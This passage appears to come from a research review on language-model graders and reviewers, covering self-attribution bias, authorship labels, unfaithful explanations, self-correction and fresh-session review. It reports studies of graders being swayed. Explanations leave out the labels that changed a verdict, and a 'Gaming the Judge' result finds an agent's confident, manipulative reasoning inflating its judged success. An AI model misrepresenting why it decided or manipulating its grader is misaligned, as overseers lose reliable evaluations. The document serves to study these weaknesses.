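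There is less evidence on newer models. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models that reason before answering had a small blind spot or did slightly better with their own error than with the user's. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B reached the right answer on school mathematics 91.6% of the time after its own error and 88.9% after the user's. Today's leading models reason, so their blind spot in this test is probably small. Few outsiders can check this, because most companies don't let users write the beginning of a model's response.

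This need not contradict the finding that reasoning doesn't reduce self-attribution bias. Noticing a slip while still working on a problem is a different task from rating a finished patch, and a model may do the first well but still be lenient when doing the second.

### Does it matter if the prompt says who wrote the work?

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether naming the author changes the rating. They put insecure patches in the user's message and varied only the wording, which attributed the patch to the grader, to another model or to no one in particular. Each grader's average risk ratings under the three wordings typically stayed within half a point of one another on the ten-point scale. Graders rated the same patches as much less risky when the patches appeared as their own earlier message. The researchers concluded that stating who wrote a patch has little effect compared with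 where it appears in the conversation.

In August 2026, Chae and colleagues reported that authorship labels do affect scores. They reused the sets of story ingredients that their ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had chosen and scored. For each model, they found 40 pairs, each with one of its own sets and one of another model's, that it had scored almost equally without labels. They then showed the model each set twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

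The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale. Who had actually chosen the set made no measurable difference. All ten graders scored sets higher under the "own" label. Compared with their scores without labels, six graders gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their "own" sets, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the others, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both.

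The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Khullar and colleagues compared the effect of labels with a much larger effect of layout, while Chae and colleagues tested whether labels have any effect at all. An effect of 0.43 on a seven-point scale corresponds to about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10, slightly more than the half-point spread that Khullar and colleagues considered small. Chae and colleagues also repeated their experiment with research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a uniform style. In that version, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement, lowered feasibility by 0.1, and raised the overall score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The patch experiment could easily contain an overall effect of that size too.

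Some real difference probably remains, and the studies differ in several respects:

| | Khullar and colleagues | Chae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work graded | Code patches with security flaws | Sets of story ingredients; research proposals |
| Question | How risky is it? | How original, coherent or exciting is it? |
| Graders | Models from 2024 and 2025 | Mostly models from 2026 |
| Labels | The grader's own, another model's, or none | The grader's own or another model's |
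| Effect of the label | Within about 0.5 points of 10 | 0.43 points of 7; 0.2 points of 10 |

The labels are too similar to explain much of the difference. The task seems the most likely cause. A grader can find a security flaw by reading the code, but a list of story ingredients contains little that settles how original it is, so a label can influence the grade more. Newer models may also respond more strongly to labels. Nobody has yet given both tasks to the same models, so this remains a guess. Chae and colleagues had no task with known answers, so their result doesn't show whether labels make graders worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

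When labels give real model names, the models' reputations also affect the grades. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge one another's blog posts under true and false names. The preference score for Claude's posts fell from 60% under their true name to 18.5% when they were labelled "Gemini". Gemini gave ChatGPT's posts 60.7% when they were labelled "Claude". If Claude prefers posts labelled "Claude", it may be favouring itself or responding to the name's reputation, as Gemini did. Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by naming no models, but their label "another language model" may still have affected the grades by emphasising that a machine did the work.

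### Labels such as "human", "AI" and "expert"

Language models judge creative writing less favourably when it is labelled as machine-written. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tested this with 30 pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each piece, and 13 language models and 556 people chose which of the two better fitted the named style. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels thus shifted the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people. In a second experiment, 14 models wrote versions and graded them all, and the shift was 25.8 points.

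Telling a grader that a machine wrote the work lowers the grade, while telling it "you wrote this" can raise the grade. A developer who truthfully labels one candidate as AI-generated and the other as human may put the AI-generated one at a disadvantage, even when the grader is an AI.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found no such weakness in a different task. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalisation. Labels attributed each comment to a person, an AI or a mixture of the two. The models' ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels. The labels affected the 505 human participants far more. They gave fallacious comments about 3.4 out of 5 when these were labelled as written by a person, with or without AI help, and 2.4 to 2.6 otherwise.

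One explanation is again that logic gives a grader more to check than literary style does. But the tests also presented the texts differently. Nahar and colleagues showed one comment at a time, while Haverals and Martin put a "human" text and an "AI" text side by side, which encourages graders to compare the labels. A checkable rule also doesn't always protect a grader from the label's influence. One of Queneau's pieces avoids the letter "e" throughout. GPT-4's version breaks the rule nine times, yet models preferred it in 11 of 38 runs when it was labeled AI and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled human. People, by contrast, chose it less often when it was labeled human. These counts are small, but the label still seems to have affected the models' choice, even though they could have checked the rule letter by letter.

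Two studies from a group at Sharif University of Technology tried a wider range of labels. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of short stories. Each pair appeared twice, with the labels swapped the second time. GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and the second 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped, a shift of 30 percentage points. Labelling one answer as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source shifted its choices by 18 points.

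Each condition had only 100 pairs, so the smaller shifts, such as 4 points between "human" and "language model" on factual questions, could easily be due to chance. The measure also subtracts changes in one direction from changes in the other, so it can understate how many individual verdicts changed.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended this to six graders and added labels for the author's age, education, gender and ethnicity. Education had the largest effect. Labelling one author as educated and the other as uneducated shifted Qwen3-235B's choices between stories by 74 points. Gender and ethnicity made little consistent difference. Averaged over all labels and graders, the shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers.

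Some of these shifts are defensible. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right than a stranger. A grader that can't verify an answer might reasonably consider its date or its author's expertise, but it should then mention them when explaining the grade.

### Explanations that leave out the label

In the 2025 study, the graders had to explain every verdict. They cited clarity, fluency or completeness, and never mentioned a label. The larger study found the same for most graders and labels. The dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 points, but none of its explanations mentioned them.

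Some explanations did mention a label, but a mention was no better than silence as evidence of whether the label had affected the choice. On factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations, and education did shift its choices. It also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of them, although ethnicity hardly changed its choices. Anyone relying on the explanations would therefore have missed most of the labels that affected choices and wrongly flagged one that had little effect.

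The literary experiment shows how a grader can find reasons for either verdict. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, the same model discussed the same two texts, once with the correct labels and once with the labels swapped. When both explanations discussed whether the texts followed a formal rule, the argument favoured a different text after the swap in 30.1% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction vocabulary when it was labelled as human-written and called it excessive when it was labelled as AI-written. Arguments about clarity favoured a different text after the swap in only 9% of cases. Some of these reversals would have happened without a swap, since the graders in the first experiment weren't fully consistent over repeated runs.

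Newer models have the same weakness when they answer questions, although nobody has repeated this test with grading. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models questions with a user's suggested answer, and asked them to end by naming any information they had relied on. The researchers then ran each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer but gave it at most once without the suggestion. Nine of the eleven models acknowledged only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

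To find out whether a label affects a grader, a developer should therefore run the grader with and without the label, as these experiments do, instead of asking it. Omitting the label is simpler, but it would not remove any preference the model may have for its own unlabelled text.

Training can make these reports more accurate, but only if it targets the part that the user reads. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to state in its reasoning when a suggestion had influenced it. The reasoning then distinguished influential from harmless suggestions with 74% accuracy, but the statement in the final answer stayed at 50%, the same as guessing. When they trained the final statement directly, on labels from the same removal test, its accuracy reached 86%.

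## Planted-error experiments: review without the conversation

Besides removing the author's label, a developer can also remove the whole conversation that led to the work. The argument for this comes from studies in which models reviewed their answers in the same conversation that produced them and often made them worse.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, look for problems in their answer and then answer again, with no outside help. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The models couldn't tell which of their answers were wrong. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics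 problems, but when it changed one, it more often made a correct answer wrong than a wrong answer correct.

Earlier papers had reported large gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains came from using the answer key to let the model try again only when its answer was wrong. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rises to 89.7%. Random guessing would raise it to about 88%, because each question has five options and two tries among the other four would correct half of the wrong answers. Another gain came from a weak first prompt, which left out instructions that the review prompt then supplied. When the researchers put better instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on that task, and reviewing its work lowered the score to 75.1%.

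*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research and found no reliable evidence that models could improve their work on general tasks when prompted to give themselves feedback. Models could usually fix an error once they had reliable feedback about it, but they had trouble finding errors themselves. Self-review did work on a few tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, because the model can check each name separately. It also worked when a tool such as a code interpreter supplied the feedback, or when developers had trained the model on many examples of corrections.

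### What has changed since 2023

Training has done the most to improve how well models correct their own mistakes. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the ordinary Gemini 1.5 Flash never improved on its first attempt at a set of mathematics problems, even with ten tries. A version trained with rewards for correcting itself did improve, though the gains levelled off soon after the second try. That year, OpenAI also trained its o1 model to notice and repair mistakes while it was still reasoning, and today's leading models work in a similar way.

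By June 2026, the blanket claim that models can't correct themselves no longer held. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on six benchmarks, again without outside feedback. Averaged over the models, the revised answers were better than the first ones on every benchmark. The largest gains came on SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. These values are hard to find but easy to check, and a second pass removed about 66% of the errors. Mistral Large's score rose from 34.6% to 65.0%.

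Where checking is hard, the gains were smaller and less clear. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. It changed 11.0% of all its answers from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong, so it abandoned more than three quarters of its originally correct answers. That looks more like answering again from scratch than finding errors. In the word game Codenames, the same model replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell slightly.

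Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with asking again and taking a vote, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempt. In the 2023 experiments, a vote among nine separate answers from GPT-3.5 got 88.2% of the mathematics problems right, while nine answers from copies of the model that read and criticised one another got 83.0%.

These studies scored revised answers and kept the review in the original conversation, so they don't show whether the same model would find more errors in a new session.

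### Four ways to review the same artifacts

Song made that comparison in *Cross-Context Review* (March 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. Song then had the model plant five errors in each, one of each type: wrong facts, contradictions, things that wouldn't work in the real environment, wording that readers could misunderstand, and omissions. One function for counting business days excluded only Sundays, so it counted Saturdays as working days. One script credited OpenAI with the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools.

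The same model reviewed every artifact three times in each of four ways. The table gives the results from the revised version of the paper. Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged the scores, so the reported F1 differs slightly from the F1 calculated from average precision and recall.

| Review | What the reviewer read | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, artifact alone | The artifact | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
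| Same session, first review | The conversation and the artifact | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The request and the artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation, the artifact and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

In both of the first two rows, the reviewer caught about 1.4 of the five planted errors. The new session's F1 is slightly higher because its list was shorter, with 3.1 other findings per artifact instead of 4.2.

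Only the second same-session review was significantly worse than the new session with the artifact alone. If the two kinds of review were equally good, a difference that large would appear by chance in about 0.4% of such experiments, after correcting for three comparisons. The corresponding chance is 5.7% for the new session with the request and 26% for the first same-session review.

The prompt may partly explain even the one significant result. As Song later published it, the prompt for the second review told the model to concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned before. A reviewer that follows this instruction will leave out errors it has already reported, and Song scored only the second list. A developer would keep both lists, and when both are counted, new sessions have no clear advantage. In the first run, the two same-session lists together contained 53 of the 150 planted errors (35.3%),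 while pairs of reviews from new sessions contained between 30.0% and 42.7%, depending on which runs Song combined.

### Why Song withdrew the claim of a clear win

The first version of *Cross-Context Review* reported that a new session clearly beat self-review in the same session, by 28.6% to 24.6%. The statistical test behind this claim used only the first of the three runs. When Song later went back to the records, the F1 scores for each run looked like this:

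| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, artifact alone | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same session, first review | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) |
| New session with the request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

Review in a new session given only the artifact ranked first in run 1 but in no other run. Its scores varied by 13.5 points between runs of the same model on the same artifacts, about twice the largest gap between the average scores of any two kinds of review.

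Song also found a problem with the third run of same-session reviews. A script had written the result files, and 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in that script. Song couldn't confirm that a model had produced them and therefore excluded the run. This was the right decision, even though including the run would make the new session significantly better than all three alternatives. The remaining same-model records also lack the model's raw output, so they are unverified too.

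Many summaries still repeat the original claim. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, also takes it as a starting point.

Language may also have affected the scores. In the first run, 20 of the 30 reviews from new sessions given only the artifact were in English, while most of the other reviews were in Korean. A program matched the findings to the planted errors partly by looking for keywords from descriptions written in Korean, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit. But the model may reason better in English, which could have raised their scores, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

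The matching program was crude in other ways. It gave a finding 3 points if it cited the same line as a planted error or 1 point if it cited a line within five of it, up to 4 points for shared keywords, and 1 point for the same error type. A finding needed only two points to match, so a complaint about something else on the same line counted as a catch. So did a finding a few lines away that shared only the error type. The program counted real faults that Song hadn't planted as false.

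For *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song adapted the matching program to Korean grammar, and the F1 of a single review in a new session was 37.6% on the same artifacts. These were new reviews, but rescoring the old ones gave similar values. Changing the program moved F1 by about nine points, more than the seven points between the best and worst of the four kinds of review. The program could easily change their order if it handles the two languages differently.

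There is also little sign that the conversation affects which errors the model notices. If it did, the errors caught by a review from a new session and one from the original session should overlap less than those caught by two reviews of the same kind. Song found an overlap of 59.9% for these mixed pairs, which is between the 52.2% for two reviews from new sessions and the 61.8% for two from the original session.

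This doesn't contradict the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured, because Song's design probably didn't trigger it. That bias depends on the work appearing as the grader's own earlier message. According to Song's published prompts, the same-session reviewer received the artifact again in the user's message, after a separate session had planted errors in it. Song didn't record what the reviewer actually received, so this isn't certain.

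### A second round of review

Human reviewers often ask the author questions and then look again. Song tried this with new sessions of the same model. One session reviewed the artifact and asked questions, another answered them, and a third reviewed the artifact using the questions and answers. The two rounds of review together caught 60.7% of the planted errors, compared with 52.9% for a single review. But the second round added about nine false findings for every additional error it caught. False findings per artifact rose from 5.2 to 8.5, and F1 fell from 37.6% to 30.3%.

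One problem was that the reviewer started to review the discussion. In one pilot case, three of its four new findings were criticisms of the author's answers. Telling the reviewer to ignore those answers helped only a little.

Adding a second review based only on the artifact did even worse, with a combined F1 of 26.3%. Some of that drop comes from the scoring. When both sessions reported the same error, the repeat counted against precision, although a developer could just delete it. If repeats didn't count, a single review would score roughly 41% and the two together 35%. Song concludes that one round is best. Someone who can check findings easily may still prefer the longer list, because it contains more of the real errors.

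Song also used new sessions to review drafts of *Cross-Context Review* itself. One session found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that didn't match the tables. Another found problems that the first had missed, including invented co-authors or wrong initials in seven of the 15 references. But the first version of the paper still credited Tsui with two figures that aren't in Tsui's paper, and wrongly said the ranking was the same in all three runs. A reviewer would have needed Tsui's paper to catch the first mistake and the results of each run to catch the second.

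### The elephant and the goldfish

The same difficulty arises in software design, where much of what a document should contain exists only in a conversation. Google Research's *Elephants, Goldfish and the New Golden Age of Software Engineering* (2026) summarises an essay that proposes two kinds of session. The elephant is a long chat in which a person and a model discuss a project and write a design document before any code exists. This chat contains the background and all the decisions. The goldfish is a new session in which a model reads only the document. If the model can't understand the plan, the document needs more detail.

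Google released a plugin for coding agents based on this idea in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Google open-sources the Elephant-Goldfish Model plugin* (2026), Google reasons that a reviewer that didn't see the design conversation doesn't pick up the blind spots in it. One goldfish explains the design back to the elephant, and if the explanation is wrong, the document goes back for more work. Other goldfish then look for gaps and hidden dependencies, and the last one decides whether the document is complete enough to build from. Google reports that thousands of its employees use the plugin every day.

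Such a reader can be very useful because it can catch gaps that a writer, who already knows the missing details, can easily overlook. In a run that Farrag examined, a goldfish correctly described a plan to support three coding agents, then asked where to find the table of supported agents. The final report included an instruction for the developer to name the file.

But a reader can understand a document perfectly and still approve the wrong design. Suppose the developer and the elephant agree that pending chat commands should expire after 60 seconds, but the document gives five minutes. The goldfish correctly explains the expiry rule as written and finds nothing wrong, because five minutes is a reasonable value and is consistent with the rest of the document. Rereading wouldn't help, since the agreed value isn't in the document. A reviewer with the conversation can find the error by comparing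 the two numbers.

### What the conversation adds

Farrag's experiment measured how much this matters. It used 47 public design documents, including the one with the timeout, and a model planted nine defects in each. Three were decisions removed from the document, three were breaches of requirements stated only in the conversation, and three were faults that a reader could find in the document itself. Another session wrote a drafting conversation of about 2,000 words for each document. The conversation mentioned each removed decision and each breached requirement once, along with seven or eight agreements that the document followed, so a reviewer couldn't succeed by reporting everything in the conversation as missing.

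A Claude Opus model reviewed every document three times with the conversation and three times without it, always in a new session. All the examples in the table come from the chat-command document.

| Planted defect | Example | Caught from the document alone | Caught with the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted decision | The design requires event logging but leaves out the decision to turn off disk writes during tests | 62.4% | 94.8% |
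| Breach of a requirement stated only in the conversation | Commands expire after five minutes instead of 60 seconds | 0.2% | 98.3% |
| Defect visible in the document | The text announces ten events, but the list has twelve | 88.4% | 87.5% |

When planting the breaches, Farrag discarded any that a test reader noticed from the document alone, so the 0.2% could only be close to zero. It confirms that the selection worked, but it doesn't estimate how often real breaches are invisible. In practice, some wrong values would look odd to an experienced reader. The 98.3% is more informative because it means the reviewer almost always noticed a conflict with a requirement stated once in 2,000 words.

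Farrag didn't filter the omissions in this way, so the 62.4% is a real measurement. Many omissions leave a trace, though others don't. For example, a reader who sees that the system logs events may well ask how the tests avoid writing to disk. Of the 141 removed decisions, the reviewer without the conversation found 79 in all three reviews, 19 in one or two, and 43 in none.

More reviews of the same kind wouldn't have found many of those 43. Farrag took the 140 omissions that two reviews without the conversation had missed and checked how many the third caught. It caught 11, while a review with the conversation caught 121. If the misses had been bad luck, the third review would have caught far more. The reviewer missed them because it lacked information that rereading can't supply.

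Seeing the conversation made almost no difference on defects visible in the document. The estimated gap between the two reviewers was 0.6 points, and the analysis ruled out a gap larger than about 4.5 points in either direction. The two thousand extra words didn't distract the reviewer or make it noticeably more lenient.

The reviewer did nearly as well with much longer conversations. For 15 of the documents, Farrag hid the same decisions in conversations of about 10,000 words, and the reviewer still caught 91.9% of the omissions and 98.5% of the breaches.

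These experiments don't test how a model reviews its own work. The prompt presented the conversation as the reviewer's own earlier exchange, but the reviewer had written neither the conversation nor the design. Given what Khullar and colleagues found, self-attribution bias would be unlikely under those conditions. A model that had drafted the document earlier in the session might judge its own departures from the requirements too leniently, even with the same information about them. The scripted conversations were also tidier than real ones, in which people change their minds and some decisions may appear only in a tool's output.

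The planted defects may also have been easier to find than real ones. Farrag added 11 documents, each with a real fault that its developers later corrected. The reviewer with a conversation found three of the faults, and the reviewer without one found four. The conversation contained nothing that wasn't already in the document, so it couldn't have helped. The rates are uncertain with so few cases, but they are far below the 88% for planted defects that readers could see.

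### More goldfish, same document

If a fresh reviewer lacks information, adding more fresh reviewers should help only a little. Google's plugin can test this because it has five review stages. Farrag ran it on the same 47 documents, with no access to the conversation, source code or a person who could answer questions. The plugin's final reports contained 44.9% of the planted defects, compared with 50.4% for a single review. The plugin typically took about nine minutes per document, and the single review less than two.

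The plugin's disadvantage in recall is uncertain because it was clear under Farrag's main method for judging matches but not under an earlier one. The single reviewer's prompt also listed the kinds of defect to look for. When Farrag removed that list, the reviewer did about equally well on omissions and caught 84.4% of the visible defects, so the prompt explains little of the result.

Three single reviews together caught 54.4% of the defects and took less time than the plugin. A developer would have to read about 69 findings, many of them repeats, compared with 21 in the plugin's report. The three reviews together caught only one of the 141 breaches of requirements stated in the conversation.

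The comparison doesn't cover everything the plugin is meant to do. The plugin's first goldfish tests whether a newcomer can understand the document, which a count of planted defects doesn't measure. Developers can also let the later reviewers read source code, which might reveal errors that aren't visible in the document.

### Giving the reviewer a record of requirements

Song's and Farrag's results seem to support opposite choices about how much context to give a reviewer. In Song's experiment, a new session did slightly worse with the original request than without it, though the difference wasn't significant. Withholding the request from three other models changed their F1 by between −0.2 and +3.0 points. In Farrag's experiment, leaving out the conversation hid nearly all breaches of requirements and a third of the omissions.

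The results differ because the two experiments planted different kinds of error. A reader can recognise most of the kinds Song planted, such as a contradiction or a false fact, without knowing what the user asked for, so seeing the request would have helped little. Apart from the visible defects, half of what Farrag's reviewers had to find was designed to be undetectable without the conversation. A fresh reader can judge whether a document is clear, consistent and factually correct, and can notice some gaps, but it can't tell whether a sensible-looking choice matches what was decided in the conversation.

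The reviewer could check that with a list of the agreements instead of the whole conversation. Each of Farrag's conversations contained 13 or 14 agreements, including those the document respected, so the list would fit on half a page. An entry such as "pending commands expire after 60 seconds" would expose the wrong timeout, and the list would also expose omissions that leave no trace. The reviewer still wouldn't see the drafts, reasoning or excuses that a developer may want to keep from it. Farrag suggests such a record but didn't test one, so we don't know whether it would work as well as the conversation.

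Giving a reviewer the requirements can also cause errors. Farrag cites a 2026 study by Jin and Chen in which models that checked code against its requirements rejected correct programs. A developer could therefore run one review with the document alone, to find out whether a newcomer would understand it, and another with the conversation record, to check each decision. Farrag proposes marking every finding with its evidence, such as two contradictory passages or a decision in the conversation, so that the developer knows where to look before changing anything.

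If the session that left a decision out of the document also writes the record at the end, it may leave the decision out of both. It is safer to write each entry when the agreement is made and have the person confirm it. If the decision later changes, the entry should be replaced, because a reviewer with an outdated record will report a correct document as wrong.

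## Experiments that show the grader the builder's reasoning

A record of requirements shows a reviewer what the builder was asked to do, but not how the builder reached its answer. The builder's reasoning could be useful evidence, because a wrong step shows why an answer is wrong. It could also persuade a grader to accept a wrong answer it would otherwise have doubted.

### The same answers with and without the reasoning

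In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models grade the same answers twice, once without the reasoning that produced them and once with it. They used 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which test factual knowledge, and GSM8K and MATH500, which test mathematics. A grader replied "certain", which counted as a pass, if it was sure the answer was correct, and "uncertain" otherwise. It had to reply without working through the problem first.

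On Natural Questions, the small model Qwen3-8B got only 23.2% of its answers right. As a grader in a new session, it passed 57.8% of them without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went the other way, from 43.0% to 18.8%. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers. Dividing these by the shares of wrong and correct answers gives the false pass and false rejection rates:

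| Grader | Agreement with the truth, without → with reasoning | False pass rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

Claude used the reasoning to catch wrong answers. Of the answers it passed, 69% were correct, up from 49%. But it also rejected 44% of the correct answers. Its agreement rose mainly because wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by more than three to one, so a grader that rejected everything would have reached 76.8% agreement. Youden's J, which weights the false-pass and false-rejection rates equally, fell from 0.62 to 0.48. The reasoning made Claude much stricter, which is an improvement only if a false pass is worse than a false rejection. DeepSeek-V3.1's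 agreement also rose, and its J increased from 0.46 to 0.52.

Easy questions can hide the harm done by showing a grader the builder's reasoning. Qwen3-8B got 94% of the GSM8K problems right, and seeing the reasoning raised its agreement as a grader from 75.2% to 94.6%. Its agreement rose because it passed nearly every answer, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12 without the reasoning. On a subset of MATH500 with 70 correct and 70 wrong answers, its agreement fell from 67.9% to 57.9%. Even GPT-4o's agreement fell on that subset, from 95.7% to 90.0%.

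### Which features of the reasoning change the verdict

Reasoning can be wrong from the start and still read well. When asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is, Qwen3-8B placed the song on the wrong album, then went through a series of plausible steps to the wrong person. Tu and colleagues suspect that weak graders accept such answers because each step fits the one before.

To test this, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. This interrupted the argument without changing the answer. In other versions, they made inserted statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The table gives the pass rates when the statements were placed at the start of the reasoning, for a set of Natural Questions answers of which 44.8% were correct.

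| Grader | No reasoning | Original reasoning | With true statements | With false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Inserting four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning led DeepSeek-V3.1 to reject 99% of the answers, nearly half of which were correct. The graders evidently responded to how the reasoning read as well as to what it proved. The position of the statements also mattered. GPT-4o passed 39.2% of the answers when the true statements came at the end. False statements usually lowered pass rates further, but adding more of them had no consistent effect. The edits don't show whether a grader can find a false step that the answer depends on, because the inserted statements were all unrelated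 to the question.

The ability of the builder made a large difference. Here is Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement with the truth on Natural Questions for each of the four builders:

| Builder | Builder's accuracy | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.2% | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.2% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 73.0% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.4% | 90.0% | 55.8% |

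When the graders saw DeepSeek's reasoning, Claude's false pass rate rose from 12% to 63%, and GPT-4o's from 17% to 87%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning is plausible and well organised even when its answer is wrong. Comparisons between builders are less certain than comparisons for the same builder with and without reasoning, because Claude's false pass rate without any reasoning varied oddly between builders, from 12% to 49%. Still, showing the reasoning helped only when Claude graded a much weaker model, whereas in self-review the builder is as strong as the grader.

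When a model grades its own work in the same session, part of its apparent favouritism may also come from reading the reasoning. On another set of questions, Qwen3-8B passed 61.4% of its own answers when it graded them in the same response. In a new session, it passed 61.7% when shown the reasoning and 53.7% when not. Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern, but Qwen3-32B didn't.

A grader that reads an agent's reasoning can overrate the agent. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) compared two web-browsing agents with nearly the same true success rate and found that confident, manipulative reasoning raised one agent's judged success about 20 points above its true success.

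### Defending an answer in a follow-up turn

The builder's reasoning may also reach the grader later, as a reply to criticism. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether the timing matters. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and selected cases in which another model had chosen a different option. The first model was right in about half of these cases, and the other model was right in the rest. In one condition, the user replied to the first model with the other model's full reasoning and asked for a final answer. In the second condition, the first model saw both answers side by side in a single prompt and was asked to pick the more accurate one.

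On average, the models switched to the other answer 56.1% of the time after a reply and 43.6% of the time when comparing the answers side by side. GPT-4.1 abandoned 23.5% of its correct answers after a reply and 13.4% side by side, while Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 80.3% and 43.4%. Only GPT-4o mini switched more often in the side-by-side comparison.

Longer arguments persuaded the models more often than shortened ones, even when the conclusion was wrong. The most effective reply was a bare assertion, "The answer should be" followed by an option, which made the models switch 84.5% of the time and give up 75.7% of their correct answers. Because half of the original answers were wrong, Kim and Khashabi also measured the net benefit of switching by subtracting the share of correct answers that the models abandoned from the share of wrong answers that they corrected. The difference was 24.6 points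 when the answers were shown side by side, 21.1 after a reply with full reasoning and 17.1 after the bare assertion. Kim and Khashabi advise users to take a disagreement to a new session and ask for a comparison there.

The models in that experiment were reconsidering their own answers, not grades. *When AI reviews science* (2026) reports a direct test of grading, in which AI referees scored scientific papers. After criticising a paper, the referee received a confident rebuttal with no new evidence. Scores rose for 81% of the papers and fell for none, with an average rise of 0.53 points across all the papers.

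Human reviewers seem harder to persuade than model graders. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), 75–81% of scores at the machine learning conference ICLR stayed the same after the authors replied, 17–23% rose and about 1% fell. The comparison is rough, because those authors could offer real evidence and some reviewers may never have looked at the paper again.

Newer models still give in to pressure, but how readily depends on the kind of pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested eleven leading models and found almost no relation between how they ranked when faced with an opposing opinion and how they ranked when faced with a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?" A developer who tests a grader with such a challenge will therefore learn little about how it would respond to a builder's argument.

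### Repeated revision against a grader that shares the history

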